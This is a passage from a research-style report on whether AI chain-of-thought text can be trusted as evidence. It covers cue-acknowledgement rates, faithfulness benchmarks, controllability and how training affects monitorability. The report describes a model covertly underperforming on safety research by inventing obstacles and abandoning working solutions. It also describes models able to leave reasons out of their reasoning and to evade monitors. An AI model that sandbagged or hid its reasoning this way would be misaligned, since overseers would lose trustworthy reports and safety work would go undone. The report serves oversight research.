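Young considers both standards defensible, and the right one depends on the reader's purpose. A mention of the professor is enough for someone looking for possible influences, since it can prompt a rerun without the professor's remark. But "I also arrive at B" would mislead someone who wants to know what caused the answer, because the same model chose another option without the remark. The strict standard suits an auditor better, but Young had no human labels to check how well the Sonnet judge applies it.

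The choice of standard also changes what his experiment shows about social pressure. Models credited the professor in only 53.9% of cases by the judge's count, the second-lowest rate among the five cues. The search-plus-panel count gave the professor the highest rate, 97.3%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion.

### Measuring agreement between the methods

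The table compares the search-plus-panel method with the Sonnet judge. "Yes" means that the method found an acknowledgement.

| Cue | Both yes | Only search plus panel | Only Sonnet judge | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Supposed earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Data tags | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grading system | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
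| Stolen answer | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

Plain percentage agreement can make two labellers look good simply because both say yes most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its overall rate of yes but handed out its labels at random. For the professor cue, the methods agree on 1,095 + 54 of 2,034 cases:

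pₒ = 1,149 / 2,034 = 0.565

The search-plus-panel method says yes in 1,978 cases (97.2%) and the Sonnet judge in 1,097 (53.9%):

pₑ = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The judge rejected 54 of the 56 texts that the search-plus-panel method rejected. It also rejected 883 others, as a stricter labeller would. The labels are therefore more closely related than a kappa this close to zero suggests. Given how often each method accepts a text, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064, even if the judge had rejected all 56.

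Kappa is much higher for the data tags, but the disagreement there is not simply a difference in strictness, because each method accepts many texts that the other rejects. Readers can distinguish this pattern from one where one method is just stricter only if a study publishes all four counts.

### Rankings that change with the method

If one method were uniformly stricter, it would lower every model's score but leave their order intact. The order changed considerably.

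| Model | Cases | Keyword search | Search plus panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
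| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 580 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the search-plus-panel method and seventh with the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Seed-1.6-Flash is last with both methods, so the data can support a warning about that model, but they can't establish which model should rank first.

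### Each model sits a different exam

Another problem, visible in the second column of the table, is that the models were scored on different sets of cases. Young ran each model 2,490 times with a written cue but scored it only on the runs where the cue changed its answer, which left 554 cases for MiniMax-M2.5 and 1,308 for Qwen3.5-27B. A model that resists most cues probably follows them mainly on questions it finds difficult, while a more suggestible model also follows them on questions it could have answered, so their acknowledgement rates describe different questions.

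The mix of cues differs too. Imagine two models that both credit the professor half the time and the stolen answer 80% of the time. The professor sways one model in 400 cases and the stolen answer in 100, and for the other model the numbers are reversed:

(400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8) / 500 = 56%

(100 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.8) / 500 = 74%

The models acknowledge each cue at the same rate, yet their scores differ by 18 points. Giving every cue equal weight would remove this gap, but each model would still be scored on a different set of questions. Researchers could restrict the comparison to cases where the same cue swayed both models, but these cases would be far fewer and perhaps unusual.

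An acknowledgement rate also doesn't measure how often cues influence a model's answers. By the Sonnet judge's labels, DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly better rate than MiniMax-M2.5. But in about 12% of all DeepSeek-R1's runs with a written cue, the cue influenced the answer and the model didn't acknowledge it, compared with 6% for MiniMax-M2.5. Seed-1.6-Flash, last in the table, had a lower share of such runs (15%) than Qwen3.5-27B (17%). This share may be more useful than the acknowledgement rate for someone choosing a model.

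Random changes in a model's answers between runs also add noise to the scores. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without a cue and right with one. When they reran the model without the cue, it solved 59% of those problems, so it could reach the cued answer to many of them unaided. Young turned off random sampling, which should reduce such changes.

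Other studies count different cases. *CRoS* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and makes them open-ended so that a model is unlikely to give the cued wrong answer by chance. This gives cleaner cases, but it removes more questions for a weak model than for a strong one. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which examines medical reasoning, defines its acknowledgement rate as the share of explanations that explicitly refer to the cue, so an explanation that mentions the cue and rejects it also counts. Suppose a cue changes 300 answers out of 1,000, and the explanations for 210 of those answers credit the cue. If 400 of the other 700 explanations mention the cue but reject it, the rate is 70% by Young's definition and 61% by this one.

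### A faithfulness measure that followed accuracy

In one test, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took a high rate of matching answers as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model had apparently not needed the chain of thought.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the measure to three families of open models. Across models and tasks, the supposed unfaithfulness rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.91), partly for arithmetic reasons. A model that is right 95% of the time both with and without a chain of thought must give the same answer on at least 90% of questions, because it is wrong on only 5% in each condition. A model that guesses at random among four options would repeat its answer only about 25% of the time.

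Some weak models favoured a particular answer letter whatever the question, so they often gave the same letter in both runs and appeared very unfaithful. When Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between runs, one small model's unfaithfulness score fell by 73 percentage points.

The correlation doesn't rule out a real difference in faithfulness, since Bentham and colleagues suggest that more capable models may hold the relevant knowledge in their parameters. But comparing an accurate model with an inaccurate one can't separate that difference from accuracy itself. Bentham and colleagues object to concluding that a model's reasoning is less faithful simply because the model is better at the task.

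In Young's experiment, by contrast, the more accurate models acknowledged the cue more often. The six most accurate credited it in 78% of cases on average, and the six least accurate in 60%. A reader who took both measures as "faithfulness" would conclude that it both falls and rises as models improve.

### Expert labels and what they capture

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench* so that researchers could check their faithfulness measures against expert labels. Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought by four models, on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. They looked for two broad faults: reasoning constructed to justify a fixed answer, and reasoning with gaps or contradictions. The most common signs of these faults were skipped steps (24%) and one-sided treatment of the options (20%).

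The two experts' kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, but Shen and colleagues measured it after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. It is therefore weak evidence of how well two independent readers would agree.

A more basic problem is that the experts saw only the text. The housing office's rationale about the leak and the wiring would probably pass because it has no gap or contradiction, even though the order of the list decided the outcome. Readers can also find faults that are hard to confirm. In one published example, a model traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The reasoning is labelled "unfaithful" on the grounds that the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the steps contain no obvious reversal.

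Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic methods against these labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful texts a method flags with the share of flagged texts that are unfaithful. A language-model judge that read the whole text did best in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, with scores from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100. But the judge's instructions described the same two faults the experts were looking for. The result therefore shows that a language model can apply the experts' guidelines much as they did. It doesn't show whether those guidelines identify the real causes of answers.

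Angdembay and colleagues re-analysed the faithfulness labels and found that they largely follow whether the answer was correct. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful text above a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. Using only whether the answer was wrong gave a score of 0.70. A prompted judge scored 0.77, but none of the purpose-built measures scored above 0.70.

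One of the measures removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the original answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ | P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without step i) |

T is the number of steps, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful text. Against the experts' labels, the measure scored 0.35, worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can rederive the answer when a step is missing, while one that is justifying a fixed answer may depend on every sentence. If so, the measure detects how much the answer depends on the text, which is useful to know but is not the property the experts labelled.

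Even the same benchmark can give different figures at different times. In the May 2026 release, 69% of the unfaithful labels belonged to wrong answers, compared with 52% according to the counts in the original paper. Until July 2026, the documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have mistaken right answers for wrong ones and vice versa.

### What newer measures count

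Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the links between steps. They first map which earlier steps logically support each later one. They then measure how far the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier text, and divide this dependence into a part that the supporting steps explain (D₂) and a remainder (D₁). The unfaithfulness score is the remainder's share:

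unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The score goes up if a model's tenth step should follow from the eighth and ninth but depends instead on an aside in the second. Liu and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent links between this score and correct answers, so it appears to avoid the problem that Bentham and colleagues identified. But the formula treats the prompt as given and measures only dependence on earlier steps. A model could therefore follow something in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or the order of a list, without saying so and still get a good score.

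*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, uses a judge to rate legibility and coverage from 0 to 4 on difficult tasks. DeepSeek-R1 reached 98% of the maximum coverage score. This score is compatible with the model's much lower acknowledgement rates because the study rates only responses with a correct answer, while all of Young's cases end in a wrong one. The study also explicitly treats faithfulness as a separate matter.

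Meek and colleagues combine faithfulness with verbosity, their term for whether the text states the factors that matter for the task. Young reports that they found a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. A combined score can hide which of the two is lacking. A model that acknowledges every cue but omits most of its working may score about the same as one that shows all its working but never mentions a cue, so comparisons need both components.

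One advantage of Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, the true positive rate times the true negative rate, over the other scores is that researchers can often check the monitor's verdict against what the agent did, without interpreting its reasoning. But the score depends on the monitor. Suppose a cautious monitor catches 60% of an agent's violations and clears 99% of its harmless runs, for a score of 0.59. A more suspicious monitor catches 90% and clears 80%, which gives the same agent a score of 0.72. Comparing agents' scores therefore means little unless the monitor, its instructions and the kind of misconduct are the same.

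There is no agreed standard for deciding which faithfulness measure is right. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that without access to a model's true reasoning, all existing measures are only proxies. Statistical significance doesn't show that a measure is right either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested several measures on two models already ranked by how often they mentioned cues. Every measure found a significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the opposite order.

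### What a study has to report

Young recommends that researchers describe their labelling method in full, apply at least two methods to the same cases, publish a range instead of one number, and be cautious about comparisons between papers. He would report his own overall result as 69.7% to 82.6%. The other problems in this section call for more detail:

- **The cases.** The wording of each cue, whether it pointed to a right or a wrong answer, the rule for counting an answer as changed, and the number of cases for each model and cue. Repeated runs without the cue show how many answers change by chance.
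- **The labels.** The keywords or the judge's full prompt, how much of each text the judge saw, and all four counts when two methods label the same cases. A sample labelled by people, who first work independently, would show how often each method is wrong by its own standard.
- **The models.** The exact version, provider, date and settings, accuracy on the same questions, and whether the researchers read the original chain of thought or a summary.
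- **The benchmark.** The release number as well as the name, since labels can change between releases.

Publishing the texts would let others fill in many of the details a paper omits. Young released his texts, judge prompts and labels. He paid $48.99 to run the Sonnet judge on all 10,276 cases, so a researcher who prefers a different standard can relabel the same texts for a similar sum.

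## Why the same reasoning text is stronger evidence from some models than others

Suppose two models at the housing office write identical paragraphs about the leak and the wiring, and neither mentions the order of the list. The paragraph is better evidence from the model that usually mentions what influenced its answers, because when it leaves out a factor, that factor more often had no influence. The evidence is stronger still if the model could not have reached the answer without writing out its reasoning and has little control over what it writes. These properties vary between models, and a developer can change them from one version to the next.

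### How much an auditor can conclude from silence

Say the auditor starts with a 50% probability that some factor, such as the order of the list, changed the answer. Let r be the model's acknowledgement rate, and assume that the model never mentions a factor that played no part. If the text doesn't mention the factor, then either the factor changed the answer and the model left it out, or the factor played no part:

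P(used | not mentioned) = 0.5 × (1 − r) / [0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.5] = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

Among the 12 models that Young compared, the Sonnet judge's labels gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest rate, 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest, 39.7%:

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale: 0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9%

Seed-1.6-Flash: 0.603 / 1.603 ≈ 38%

Silence from DeepSeek's model nearly settles the matter, while silence from ByteDance's leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the factor changed the answer.

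The 50% starting point is arbitrary. An auditor who began at 10% would end at about 1% for the first model and 6% for the second. Assuming no false mentions makes both models' reasoning look like slightly stronger evidence than it is. If each model also mentioned the factor in 20% of the cases where it played no part, an auditor starting at 50% would end at 11% and 43%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that r applies to the factor in question. Young planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions, and his rates pool the five that gave the models text to acknowledge. For the professor's opinion alone, the average rate across the models was 53.9%, which would leave a 32% chance. A preference for the first item in a list gives the model no sentence to quote, so the acknowledgment rate for that preference could be far lower. At a rate of zero, the formula returns 50%, the same as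 before the auditor read the text.

An auditor who can't measure r for the factor that matters needs some other reason to expect the model to mention it.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. The first is necessity, because a model can't succeed at some tasks without writing out intermediate results. The second is propensity, a habit of thinking aloud even when the task doesn't require it.

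Emmons and colleagues (2025) studied necessity by varying how much work a hint takes to use. A simple hint might state that the answer is 391, while a harder one might give the answer as the result of a long calculation. According to Dhoot's post on the forum LessWrong, they found that models readily follow simple hints, even wrong ones, but have to write out the computation in the chain of thought when a hint requires real computation. Dhoot found the same effect in eleven models.

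METR's experiment with difficult clues suggests how strong this evidence can be. Only three of its 21,272 runs plausibly left out both the working and any mention of the clue. Putting that rate into the formula above gives a chance of about one in 7,000 that the model used the clue when its text contains neither.

If a task is so hard that a model has to write out reasoning to do it, some of that reasoning will be in the text. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the model could write only the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

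Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. UK AISI estimated how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models reached about six minutes.

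Suppose Astra and an earlier model submit identical written solutions to a problem that takes the student 20 minutes. The earlier model probably needed its written steps, so they are good evidence of how it reached the answer. Astra may not have needed them, so the same steps could be a write-up of an answer it reached in another way. Astra may still have relied on every line, but the problem's difficulty gives the auditor no reason to think so.

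Most office decisions fall well below either threshold. Some models might have to write down the sums to work out a benefit from twelve months of irregular earnings, with deductions and changing rates. They wouldn't have to write anything down to choose between a leak and a broken lift, and following the order of a list requires almost no reasoning. An auditor can test a decision by having the same model answer the request many times without a chain of thought. If it chooses the leak just as often, the auditor can't trust the paragraph about the wiring on the grounds that the model needed to write it.

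### When writing it down is only a habit

Korbak and colleagues report that the reasoning of misbehaving models often contains remarks such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". They can't tell how often models write this reasoning because they need to and how often out of habit. The difference matters because a habit can change without any loss of ability. They suggest that a model might stop thinking aloud if it becomes aware that someone monitors its reasoning, or if training penalises long chains of thought, which encourages it to skip important steps.

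Text that a model writes out of habit can still reveal misbehaviour. If the housing model writes that it takes the first request by default, the auditor has a strong lead whether or not the model had to write it. Text that shows no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence when the model didn't have to write it. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require thinking aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but doesn't by itself provide strong evidence of safety.

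OpenAI found a case of this in Astra, and thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes its findings. Its researchers noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

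The researchers then gave Astra coding tasks that differed only in their framing. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. The framing works like a planted cue, so the comparison gives the researchers evidence of a cause that the text usually omits. Someone reading only the text would have seen an agent running into one obstacle after another.

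The texts were still somewhat informative, because even a brief ethical doubt was a sign that underperformance might follow. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, knows of no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model considers the tasks suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits his explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the effect, so reasoning that didn't mention the framing would have been reasonable evidence that the effect was absent in Sol, but poor evidence of that in Astra, only one model generation later.

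### How far a model can choose what it writes

A model that usually writes out its reasoning might still be unable to leave something out deliberately. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by instructing a model to change its chain of thought in some way and counting how often it complies. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 such tasks. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Other instructions concern the style of the reasoning or require a particular phrase.

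The 13 models in the study mostly failed. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models it tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a much higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, that model was among the 13 but was already a year old, so OpenAI's range for "current" models may exclude it.

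The models controlled their final answers far better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%, so the low scores for reasoning aren't simply due to poor instruction-following. In one run, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. OpenAI saw such failures as good news for monitoring, because a model that can't avoid one word on request may also be unable to disguise its reasoning.

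That reassurance didn't last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats controllability as part of monitorability under adversarial conditions. The second column below shows the card's scores for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The third column applies them to the earlier calculation. This assumes that each model would otherwise credit a factor 89.9% of the time, like DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but is trying to leave the factor out and succeeds as often as it complies with OpenAI's instructions. The effective acknowledgement rate is then 0.899 × (1 − c), where c is the controllability score.

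| Model | Controllability | Chance that an unmentioned factor changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 39% |

If Astra were trying to hide the factor, its silence would be about as informative as Seed-1.6-Flash's, even with the best acknowledgement rate in Young's comparison. The third column illustrates the scale of the change but is not an estimate for these models, because nobody has shown that avoiding a word is as hard as leaving out a reason.

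Length also matters because controllability falls as the reasoning gets longer. The Decoder gives GPT-5.4 Thinking a score of 0.3% at 10,000 characters, which is probably more than 2,000 tokens, so comparing that figure with Astra's 60.9% would exaggerate the change. In UK AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, but 凤凰网 reports that they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Auditors therefore have somewhat less reason to dismiss a very long chain of thought as managed text than a short one.

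All these tests measure what a model can do when asked, so the AISI results don't show how often models shape their reasoning unprompted in ordinary use. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that in some tests, models with greater control over the text were no better at evading monitors. But thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor evades monitors better than Astra in other tests.

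### What training does to these conditions

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looks for the causes of both changes. It uses two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which bears on necessity, and the other is controllability. The researchers consider both proxies imperfect but conclude that, together, they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

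#### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought. A likely explanation is that good prediction often requires computation. For example, to predict what follows "17 × 23 =" in a document, a model has to do the multiplication before the next token, without writing out intermediate steps.

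OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that produced striking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The post predicts further transformative capabilities when the logarithm falls to around 0.68 to 0.70, along with further decline in today's main methods of auditing alignment. It proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a milestone such as a successor to monitors that read chains of thought.

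This makes the loss of necessity difficult to avoid. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, and the models also become better at reasoning without writing. Unlike a badly chosen reward, this loss isn't a mistake that a developer could simply correct.

#### Architecture

The November study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but it is less clear whether such a change explains Astra. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before each token, which fits the unconfirmed press reports of a looped transformer. A Chinese account of the dispute, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, says OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki replied that the computation in current frontier models,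 including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Depth here means the number of sequential steps before the next token. The reply rules out a model that loops many times through a stack as deep as GPT-4's, but not one that loops through only part of such a stack or through a shallower one.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour and doubts that it explains why Astra's chains of thought are short. As 华尔街见闻 summarises his argument, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

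Raschka's explanation would be good news for auditors, because a short text can still contain every step that mattered. If the model does more of the work between tokens, the text leaves some steps out. Auditors can't tell which is happening from length alone. Tests without a chain of thought are more informative, and UK AISI's suggest that Astra can do a great deal of work without writing. Raschka may still be right about ordinary use, since a model that can work without writing doesn't always do so.

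#### Reinforcement learning and model-generated data

The evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces controllability. According to The Decoder, the CoT-Control study found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the kind DeepSeek used for R1, reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on model-generated data. The kind of reward or the mix of tasks may explain the difference. Until researchers have worked this out, an auditor who knows only that a developer used reinforcement learning can't tell whether it made the model more or less controllable.

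Rewards that depend on the reasoning itself are more worrying in principle, because if a model learns not to admit misconduct, an auditor can't treat the lack of an admission as evidence that it behaved well. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally introduced such rewards by grading the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid such grading.

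Korbak and colleagues describe subtler forms of the same pressure. Training a model to write attractive final answers may also change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A company that reads chains of thought to find and fix flaws in its training tasks may, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose flaws don't show in the text. Outsiders can't see any of this in the text, so they depend on developers to disclose how they trained the model.

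#### Cost

Developers and customers can also preserve some of a model's need to reason in writing by choosing a less capable model and letting it write more. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power to produce answers that are no better, so it is slower and more expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

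### The trend in testing

UK AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight could get worse in many ways. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report results the institute has since obtained from pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

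UK AISI and OpenAI have different interests, so their agreement on the direction of the trend is some evidence for it. But their evidence overlaps, since Astra provides the most striking figures in both cases. Neither institution has an agreed way to convert a score on mathematics or word avoidance into the reliability of an ordinary rationale, and a steep rise in one model's controllability doesn't show that every developer's models are changing at the same rate. Still, the trend is a good reason to distrust old measurements. An auditor who checked the housing office's model in the spring can't assume that a text from its successor deserves the same confidence in the autumn.

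### Training a model to be more informative

The direction of change isn't fixed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a chain of thought C and an output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the text, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A text that doesn't reduce this uncertainty scores zero. The method doesn't need human labels or a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular reader.

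The researchers tried this training method on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable after earlier training. One had been trained to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained further on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not become less monitorable, the method made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses and made the text more relevant to the final answer.

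Those results suggest that a developer could undo some of the damage done by other training. They are less helpful for explaining a model's choice, because a text can predict an output perfectly without naming its cause. "The leak comes first because of the wiring" makes clear which repair the housing model will choose, and would score highly even if the model always takes the first request in the list. Before an auditor could be more confident that a cue such a model doesn't mention had no effect, researchers would have to plant cues again and check whether the model's acknowledgement rate had also risen.

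## Why reasoning texts from different models are hard to compare

Even if two models' chains of thought deserved equal trust, someone comparing them would still have to decide whether they give the same reasons.

### Two refusals of one loan

Take an invented case. A lender runs each application through two models, and both refuse a self-employed courier who wants £12,000 for a van. Model A writes:

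> Decline. The applicant has traded for only 14 months, and her income ranges from £1,100 to £3,400 a month. With her existing car loan, she could not afford the new repayments in a weak month.

Model B writes:

> She wants £12,000 over four years, which is about £300 a month. She already pays £310 a month on a car loan. Together, that's 28% of her average income of £2,200, under the 35% limit, so she can afford it. Wait, she missed a card payment in March. But she paid it nine days later, so I'll leave that aside. The accounts cover just over a year and we normally want two, so I can't rely on the average. I'm declining the loan because the risk is too high.

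The lender has trouble listing the models' reasons, even though they look the same at first because both concern the unreliable income of a young business. Model A's second sentence contains two facts, the short trading history and the uneven income. These could be two reasons, or one if the history matters only because it makes the income hard to predict.

Model B's rationale shows the arithmetic, while Model A's contains only a conclusion. A reader can calculate that £610 of repayments would take 55% of the income in the weakest month, but Model A's rationale doesn't include what share would be acceptable or why 14 months is too short. Model A may be applying the two-year rule found in Model B's rationale, or no rule at all.

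Models can describe the same fact in different words, or seem to disagree when they are judging different things. "Traded for only 14 months" and "the accounts cover just over a year" probably describe the same fact. Model A's "unaffordable" refers to the worst month and Model B's "affordability is fine" refers to the average one, so they don't contradict each other.

Model B's text also mentions the missed card payment but then drops it, so the payment should not count as a reason unless "too much risk" includes it. If the lender runs Model B again, the new text might start with the missed payment and never calculate a percentage. The difference between the two models might then be no larger than the difference between two runs of Model B.

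One way to decide is to ask what the courier would have to change. If Model A's rationale is right, she could pay off the car loan, because the new repayments alone would take 27% of her income even in the weakest month. Model B's rationale suggests that she should wait ten months until she has two years of accounts. For her, then, the reasons differ. For a lender who only wants to know how many refusals involve unreliable income, they are the same. (Whether either change would really reverse the decision is a causal question, which the texts can't answer.)

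### Where one step ends and the next begins

Most comparison methods first cut each text into steps. *TRACES* (2026), a paper about stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. It lists the main options for dividing a text. Researchers can cut at sentences or paragraphs, cut based on the model's uncertainty about its next token, or ask a language model to make the cuts.

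According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the great majority of studies split reasoning text at every blank line, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule but notes that few studies have tested it directly. The main evidence for the rule is a large set of human-labelled mathematics solutions, in which a new paragraph often marked a new subgoal.

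*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tested how the rule for splitting a text into units affects the results. It labelled the kinds of mental process in each paragraph and found exactly one kind in 82.2% of paragraphs. When it split 100 chains of thought by sentence instead, the average number of units per text rose from 111.7 to 182.3, but the overall mix of processes stayed broadly the same, with a largest shift of 6.15%. The mix therefore seems fairly robust, but a step count means little unless the splitting rule is known. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which tests models that reason about images, tells its judge to expect between three and ten steps per text.

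A rule for dividing reasoning into steps can also suit one model better than another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied a single rule to four models and had to exclude between 0.0% and 14.0% of the steps, depending on the model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead uses a separate list of transition words for each model. On 545 texts from a small DeepSeek model, 91.5% of the resulting pieces matched a division made by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the others should have been cut further. However, GPT-5 Mini is not an authority on where steps end. If each model has its own list, a difference in step counts between two models may also come from the lists.

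Using a language model to split the text into steps brings other problems. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs it to follow the text's numbering, bullets or paragraphs if there are any, and otherwise to start a new step at each new inference. A model that numbers ten small points will get ten steps, while one that makes the same points in continuous prose may get four. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model may place the boundaries differently on each attempt and may alter the text while marking it, so an auditor would have to check the marked copy against the original.

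These choices affect any percentage based on a count of steps. The missed card payment takes up a third of Model B's rationale if the lender counts paragraphs, and a fifth if it counts sentences.

### Text similarity

The simplest comparison needs no steps at all. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

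cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of u and v as vectors. The input is two complete texts and the output is one number, at most 1.

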